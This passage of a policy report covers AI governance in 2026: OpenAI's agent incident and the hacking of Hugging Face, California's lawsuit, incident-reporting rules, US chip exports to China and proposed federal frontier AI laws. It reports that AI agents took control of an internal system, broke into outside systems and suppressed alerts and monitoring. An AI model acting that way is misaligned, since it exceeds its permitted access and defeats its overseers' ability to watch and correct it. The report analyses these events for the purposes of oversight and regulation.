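METR also acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editorial decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and the extra data OpenAI supplied suggests real cooperation. But the investigation could not establish why OpenAI let the tests continue after 27 June, which is probably the first thing a regulator would ask. Answering that requires internal emails and interviews with managers, and the power to demand them.

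According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing, noting that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Mission Local reported in September that lawmakers' demands for records had achieved little.

### California's suit against OpenAI

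Bonta had a stronger tool, the investigative subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which the state had not learned through SB 53. These are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions.

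On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It makes two claims, both under general laws that apply to any business:

- **Unfair competition:** OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance:** Its unsafe testing endangers a considerable number of people, and this potential harm outweighs the testing's value to society.

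California wants the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 cases as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. The court could count violations differently, but its orders would probably still affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

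OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct its models' behaviour. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. Bonta has to show a danger to a large number of people, but the best-documented harm was to one company. OpenAI can also reply that developers need to test dangerous abilities to build safeguards against them. OpenAI's own technical report contains useful evidence for the state on the first claim. In it, OpenAI describes how staff let a test continue after the June alert and restarted such tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI also admits that some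 early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

This gives developers a reason to investigate less thoroughly, because any findings they publish may help a prosecutor. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, cooperative companies attract the most scrutiny. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage, especially if a routine report did not itself lead to punishment. But complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape punishment for reckless testing by reporting it promptly.

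### Incident rules in Britain and other countries

On 12 October Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The amendments would also make sure that somebody could review the serious cases. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre will also work with a government department on ways to contain agents that get out of control. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says the rules' success will depend on which organisations they cover and how they define an incident.

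In July, agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real targets, and AISI notified the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, according to Eastern Eye. A reporting rule should therefore cover bodies such as AISI as well as developers.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. There were also clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents, and cross-border information sharing.

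The 2026 incidents fit this finding. Australia, for example, had a capable cyber-intelligence service, but OpenAI's warning reached it through a public mailbox. But a study based on public documents cannot account for confidential arrangements, and may overrate rules that seem strong as written. California had a reporting law, a designated office and a deadline, but officials decided that these did not apply to the year's best-known AI incident.

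### Whether compulsory reporting would have helped

A duty to report the attack itself would have changed little. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and told the company, and it had briefed the US government by the next day. By then the attack had been over for a week. Officials could have learned something in time to act only if OpenAI had also been required to report its earlier failures of control.

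The dates below assume that such a rule had existed and that the deadline ran from the day OpenAI noticed each sign. They are based on New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| What OpenAI noticed | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages and internet access, around 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
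| Suspicious activity from a hacking test, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of an internal system, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Under a 72-hour reporting limit, officials would have received all three earlier signs before the break-in, but only the first under a 15-day limit. Even with timely reports, they might not have acted in time. OpenAI's own security leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July, so a state official with a short summary would probably have missed it too. OpenAI could also have said, truthfully, that it had blocked the route the agents had used. California's emergency office had no power to stop a test. The White House had shown in June that it could act against a developer within a day, but it would first have needed someone to explain why this report was alarming.

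A legal duty to notify the government would more likely have helped inside OpenAI. An on-call engineer can decide alone to let a test continue, but notifying the government would normally involve a senior manager and a lawyer, who might have asked more questions. Reports from several developers could also have revealed a pattern. If the reported date for Google's case is right, agents from two companies had entered outside systems by the end of May, and officials could have warned likely targets weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

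Such a rule would produce many reports of little importance, and agencies would need technical staff to sort them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice first and a fuller report after they have dealt with the emergency, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. This would make near-miss reporting manageable for companies. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to share reports with other governments.

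Reporting deadlines help only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the Australian intrusion, and 54 of those days passed before the company discovered what its agent had done. A 72-hour rule would have cut the remaining 30 days to three. Swaelens therefore argues that reporting rules need to be paired with monitoring of agents as they work. Such monitoring may not be reliable either, since OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

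## AI chip exports to China

Unlike incident reports, chip controls act before a model is built, because a country without enough advanced chips cannot train a frontier model. The US government has clear legal power to refuse a chip sale. It exercises this power through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. Yet in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him for months.

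### How chip controls and licences work

Chips are easier to control than algorithms or data because they are physical objects, a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them, and only a few companies can design and make the best ones. But export controls are imperfect, since Chinese developers can buy chips from the Chinese company Huawei, smuggle in American chips, or rent American chips in other countries.

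A company that wants to export a controlled chip to China applies to BIS for a licence. According to VnExpress' *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy decide on the application, and a licence usually lasts four years. Officials review some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless they have a strong reason to approve. Exporters don't have to complete the sales a licence allows, and they leave many licences partly unused. BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that the law keeps applications confidential but lets leaders of the relevant congressional committees request the data.

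### From the H20 to the H200

In early 2025 the best AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China was the H20, which it had weakened to comply with US rules. In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for controls on the H20. The administration prepared controls but put them on hold in early April after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, according to two unnamed sources cited in KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). About a week after that report, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because of a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025)).

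In July the administration changed its mind again and promised the licences, days after Huang met Trump. The next month Trump asked for 20% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China and settled for 15%. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying H20s. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that the White House hoped China would accept a better chip. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government.

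US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value processed

An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H20's is about 2,400, so the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful by this measure. In January 2026 BIS moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if they also met a limit on memory speed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions:

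- Exports must not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

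Exporters certify most of this themselves, so the conditions depend on BIS being able to check what they say.

### Nvidia's access and its opponents

Nvidia increased its lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Its most valuable contacts were its executives' direct conversations with Trump and senior officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that Trump and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had discussed the H200 deal at least a dozen times, Stocktwits reports. Huang gave a lower estimate, telling House members in December 2026 that he spoke to Trump and Lutnick "a handful of times" a year each, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's legal team received White House ‘guidance’ before Congressional testimony*. Two people told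 CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, sometimes called Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), several times a day.

Opponents of the chip sales also had access to decision-makers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials reportedly blocked Nvidia's request to sell China a weakened version of its newer Blackwell chip, weeks before Trump approved the H200 (TBPN Digest's *Trump approves Nvidia H200 chip sales to China* (2025)). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, publicly told David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that his own advice to the president was not to sell H200s to China. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would have let Congress block such sales.

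But Nvidia won the main contest in Congress that year. The Gain AI Act, proposed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before any went to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort against the measure with White House support, and that negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill.

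### Whether access changed the policy

The timing suggests that Nvidia's access to Trump helped it, at least in July 2025. Trump said that month that he had looked into breaking up Nvidia before he got to know Huang. But the Mar-a-Lago dinner got Nvidia only a brief delay, and its access didn't get the Blackwell chip approved. AMD, a competitor, received the same assurances as Nvidia in July. There are also three other explanations.

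**Dependence on American technology.** Huang told Trump that restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-reliance, and that the United States should keep them dependent on American chips (Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*). A related argument, that Huawei already offered comparable systems, persuaded Trump to allow the H200, according to a person cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). This explanation is compatible with the one based on access, since Huang made the argument in person. But Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of both chips weakens the argument, because it suggests that China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sells.

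**Trade bargaining.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip" in talks over China's exports of rare-earth minerals, which American factories need. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) notes that Bessent had earlier denied any such link. A former official similarly told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that the administration would do little on export controls until it had settled most of its trade agenda. Bargaining explains the July reversal well and would also explain why AMD benefited. It explains the H200 decision less well, because a trade truce was already in place and China's government had little to gain from a concession it was telling its companies not to use.

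**Revenue.** Trump asked for a share of H20 sales only after his administration had promised the licences, so money cannot explain the July decision. For the H200, the government's share was part of the deal from the start. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Teter testified that Trump negotiated the share personally with Huang, and that Teter had warned the company there was no legal way to hand over profits (The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). US law prohibits charging for export licences. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, so the government could instead put a 25% tariff on those that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. The January rule ensures that the chips enter the country by requiring testing in an American laboratory.

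Trade bargaining therefore looks like the better explanation for the H20 decision, while access probably mattered more for the H200 decision. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the approval. That looks bad, but the timing alone doesn't prove that Nvidia gave the money in exchange for the approval.

Nvidia's access to decision-makers is clearest in the negotiations over detailed licence conditions. On a call in January 2026, Teter told more than a dozen officials that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang and that the president "wants this to go fast", according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Officials wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed for a threshold in the tens of thousands. According to a committee summary of Teter's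 testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Nvidia also collected edits to the proposed conditions from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended buyers, and Kessler asked Teter to present their views to US agencies. The Commerce Department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants. It is unclear whether officials adopted any of the edits.

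### What the licensing records show

On 19 November 2026 Mast published licensing records for December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, as Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports. None had shipped by 11 May. Four groups account for more than half of the approvals:

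| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About 75,000 | About 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | About 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None reported |

If every approved chip were as powerful as an H200, the chips would fill almost nine clusters of the size that Biden's 2023 order required owners to report. Alibaba and Tencent are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found some approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces.

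The chips stayed out of China mainly because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China, Shepardson and Freifeld report, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. So the H200 decision had little direct effect on China's computing power in 2026 and raised little revenue, but it did show what BIS was prepared to approve.

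### The bureau's capacity

BIS has the legal authority that CAISI lacks, but both have too few staff. BIS lost 101 employees, or 19%, in about a year, which implies a fall from about 530 to 430, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*. Approvals were taking months, partly because Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself. He reportedly told companies to "simply call him to have a license approved", which makes access to a decision-maker part of the procedure. BIS expected each of its two main chip rules of 2026 to bring about 100 more applications a year. Republicans in Congress were trying to increase its budget in January, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

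BIS also has little independent information on where chips are. It relies on sellers' records, and its agents need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a data centre abroad. Meeks says Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they reached China. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Huang, who had long said he saw no evidence of diversion, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

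### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that some were going to China. According to the government's account in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

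Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* reports that Teter called Kessler in late summer 2025 to ask about the inquiry. Kessler let him contact the investigators, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an open case. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Justice Department officials feared the contact had tainted the investigation. Nvidia says it wanted to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. The New York Times reported that the transfer to the Justice Department came after Nvidia's approach. The transfer isn't evidence of leniency, since that department can bring criminal charges.

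The delay in restricting Megaspeed is harder to defend. A Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had understated its Megaspeed sales to the government by about 50,000 chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies (EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026)). Commerce listed it on 23 November, after weeks of press coverage. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges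 against it.

### Rented chips and the defence bill

The controls of 2022 and 2023 restricted chip sales but did not clearly cover renting, so data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought American chips and rented them to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is more than the total number of chips BIS had approved for sale to China by 11 May.

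On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to a combined total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier must resolve the doubt about who they are before shipping. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not yet cover Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States.

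BIS noted in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which the law firm WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions the rule's legal basis, because it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. The same problem weakened BIS's case for controlling Anthropic's hosted models. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will be strict with Nvidia, given Trump's support for its chief executive, Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November, while Nvidia's board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors.

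Congress was less sympathetic. By 4 December leaders of both parties had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass, Eastland reports:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
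- The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

The first would apparently leave the H200, an older chip, under case-by-case review. The second could help BIS more, because the agency would rely less on sellers' records. In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that reliable location tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can report its chips' locations.

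## Congress and the attempt to write a federal frontier AI law

The chip measures in the defence bill show that Congress can agree on AI when leaders of both parties want the same thing, but as of December 2026 it had not passed a law on frontier developers. By then members were debating compulsory audits, government testing before release and emergency shutdowns, whereas the main proposal in 2025 had been to stop the states from regulating AI.

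### What Congress can do, and who advises it

Congress can create legal duties and powers, set the budgets of agencies such as CAISI, and issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. The majority party controls nearly all subpoenas because it runs the committees. The members who wrote to Lutnick about the export controls on Anthropic, and the Democrats who wrote to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face, could only request answers. A new law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

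Committee staff do much of the drafting, and most also cover many other subjects. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for them, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and assesses new technologies. Fellowship programmes lend scientists and engineers to congressional offices. None of these bodies tests frontier models, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Members depend on federal agencies and AI companies for direct evidence of what a model can do.

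In May 2026, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos finding software flaws. The committee's cybersecurity panel held a hearing the next month. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists witnesses from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security company Corridor, Google, and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded. It lists no government testers. The demonstration probably taught members more than a briefing paper could have, but Anthropic chose what to show them.

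A few members know AI well. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill on CAISI, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November 2026 members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that it will help write bills and respond quickly to incidents, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot demand records, so after another incident like the one in July it would know only what those contacts were willing to tell it.

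### From a moratorium to a draft law

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws, dominated the debate for a year. The industry argues that developers cannot comply with 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of this is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The bill count is also a poor guide to the burden on frontier developers, since only three states have passed frontier safety laws and these are largely copied from one another.

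| Date | Attempt at preemption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A moratorium in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Put pressure on states but displaced no law |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
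| June 2026 | Three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills |
| July 2026 | Narrower, permanent preemption in the FRONTIER Act | A sponsor began to rewrite it in November |

The moratorium would have taken federal money from states that enforced their AI laws. Its main champion, the Republican senator Ted Cruz, said in September 2025 that the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). When Republicans tried to add it to the defence bill, a group of House members wrote to the leaders of both chambers to object. Trump then turned to an executive order, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money.

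A president cannot repeal state laws, but the order had some effect. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to say which laws were onerous, yet the threat to broadband money led Virginia legislators to hold back, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat a sitting Republican by 69.5% to 30.5% in the primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters there evidently did not punish him for the bill, though one local race is weak evidence about the country as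 a whole.

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits every six months. The 269-page draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

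Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups attacked it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze in court against laws it was not meant to cover. This is plausible because the line between developing a model and using it is unclear. A company accused of selling a harmful chatbot could argue that the state was really regulating how it had trained the model.

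*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but argued that its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) argued from the other side that preemption could not pass without a bipartisan compromise. Both accepted that a federal law would have to contain real duties, which the 2025 moratorium lacked.

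Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into several bills so that each House committee could handle its own subject. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Over the summer, the science committee approved the bills assigned to it. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers are in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bill that went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on 23 July.

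### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as California. It divides developers into tiers by size, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size, measured over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
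| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed verifier assess its safety measures, with a report at least every six months |

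A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending test to count as large, so a company without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Within 180 days, this official would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California's law lacks. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms let companies build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The bill gives the office no money except fees to cover the cost of registration.

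The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

This test is hard to apply. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring society $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $60 billion and the model fails. No existing safety test could tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. The verifier would also have to forecast the model's economic benefits, which safety testers are not trained to do.

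The rules on independence are stronger than those for METR's investigation of OpenAI. Very large developers must give the verifier access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The verifier sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first. The company still chooses and pays the verifier, but the Under Secretary can revoke the verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report too many problems rather than too few.

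The bill is weaker on ensuring that developers act on a verifier's recommendations. A developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to them, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to follow them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

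The bill's incident-reporting rules close several gaps in California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to a model's weights. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified, and OpenAI's earlier discovery that agents had taken over an internal system might have too. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could say that a model in a test had merely behaved unexpectedly.

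### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage as California's law.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days and has the burden of justifying the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days. Anyone who violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to 10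 years.

This is a much clearer procedure than the one Anthropic faced in June. Under it, Lutnick would have had to explain the danger in writing and say what would end the restriction. On the published evidence, the technique that Amazon's researchers found would not have met the standard for an order. But the protection in court is limited, because judges could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar episode could begin and end without a judge reviewing it.

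The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June controls, because Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. A future administration could likewise present an order as an ordinary export control.

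### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft. States could no longer impose their own catastrophic-risk requirements on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws to developers. California's suit against OpenAI rests on general laws, so it could probably continue. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the new rules.

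The preemption is broader in one respect, because it no longer has a three-year limit. The bill also sets no start date for the preemption, but it would give developers a year to publish their first federal framework. If the preemption took effect when the president signed the bill, California's framework rules would lapse months before the federal ones began. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked for this gap to be closed.

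### Rival proposals

Members and companies disagree most about who should examine a model and who may stop it.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Stage | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Development, release and internal use | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | National Security Agency | Before release | Government, until the developer follows the agency's recommendations |
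| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, as well as private assessors | Before release, with periodic checks on internal use | Nobody in government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Release and use | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Training, internal use and release | Government, including during training |

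Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced his bill on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Before releasing a model or a substantially modified version of it, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that might help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

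Of the two congressional bills, this one comes closer to the policy of testing every model and delaying the dangerous ones. But if the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. If the agency used all 60 days for each review, it would have about four models to examine at a time at the recent pace of releases, plus any modified versions. The bill also does little about models that a company never releases, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

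OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, has the same escape clause for missed deadlines and would not let CAISI block a release. Developers would have to publish the findings and say how they had responded. OpenAI is cautious because it thinks a new agency should get duties only as it gains the staff to carry them out.

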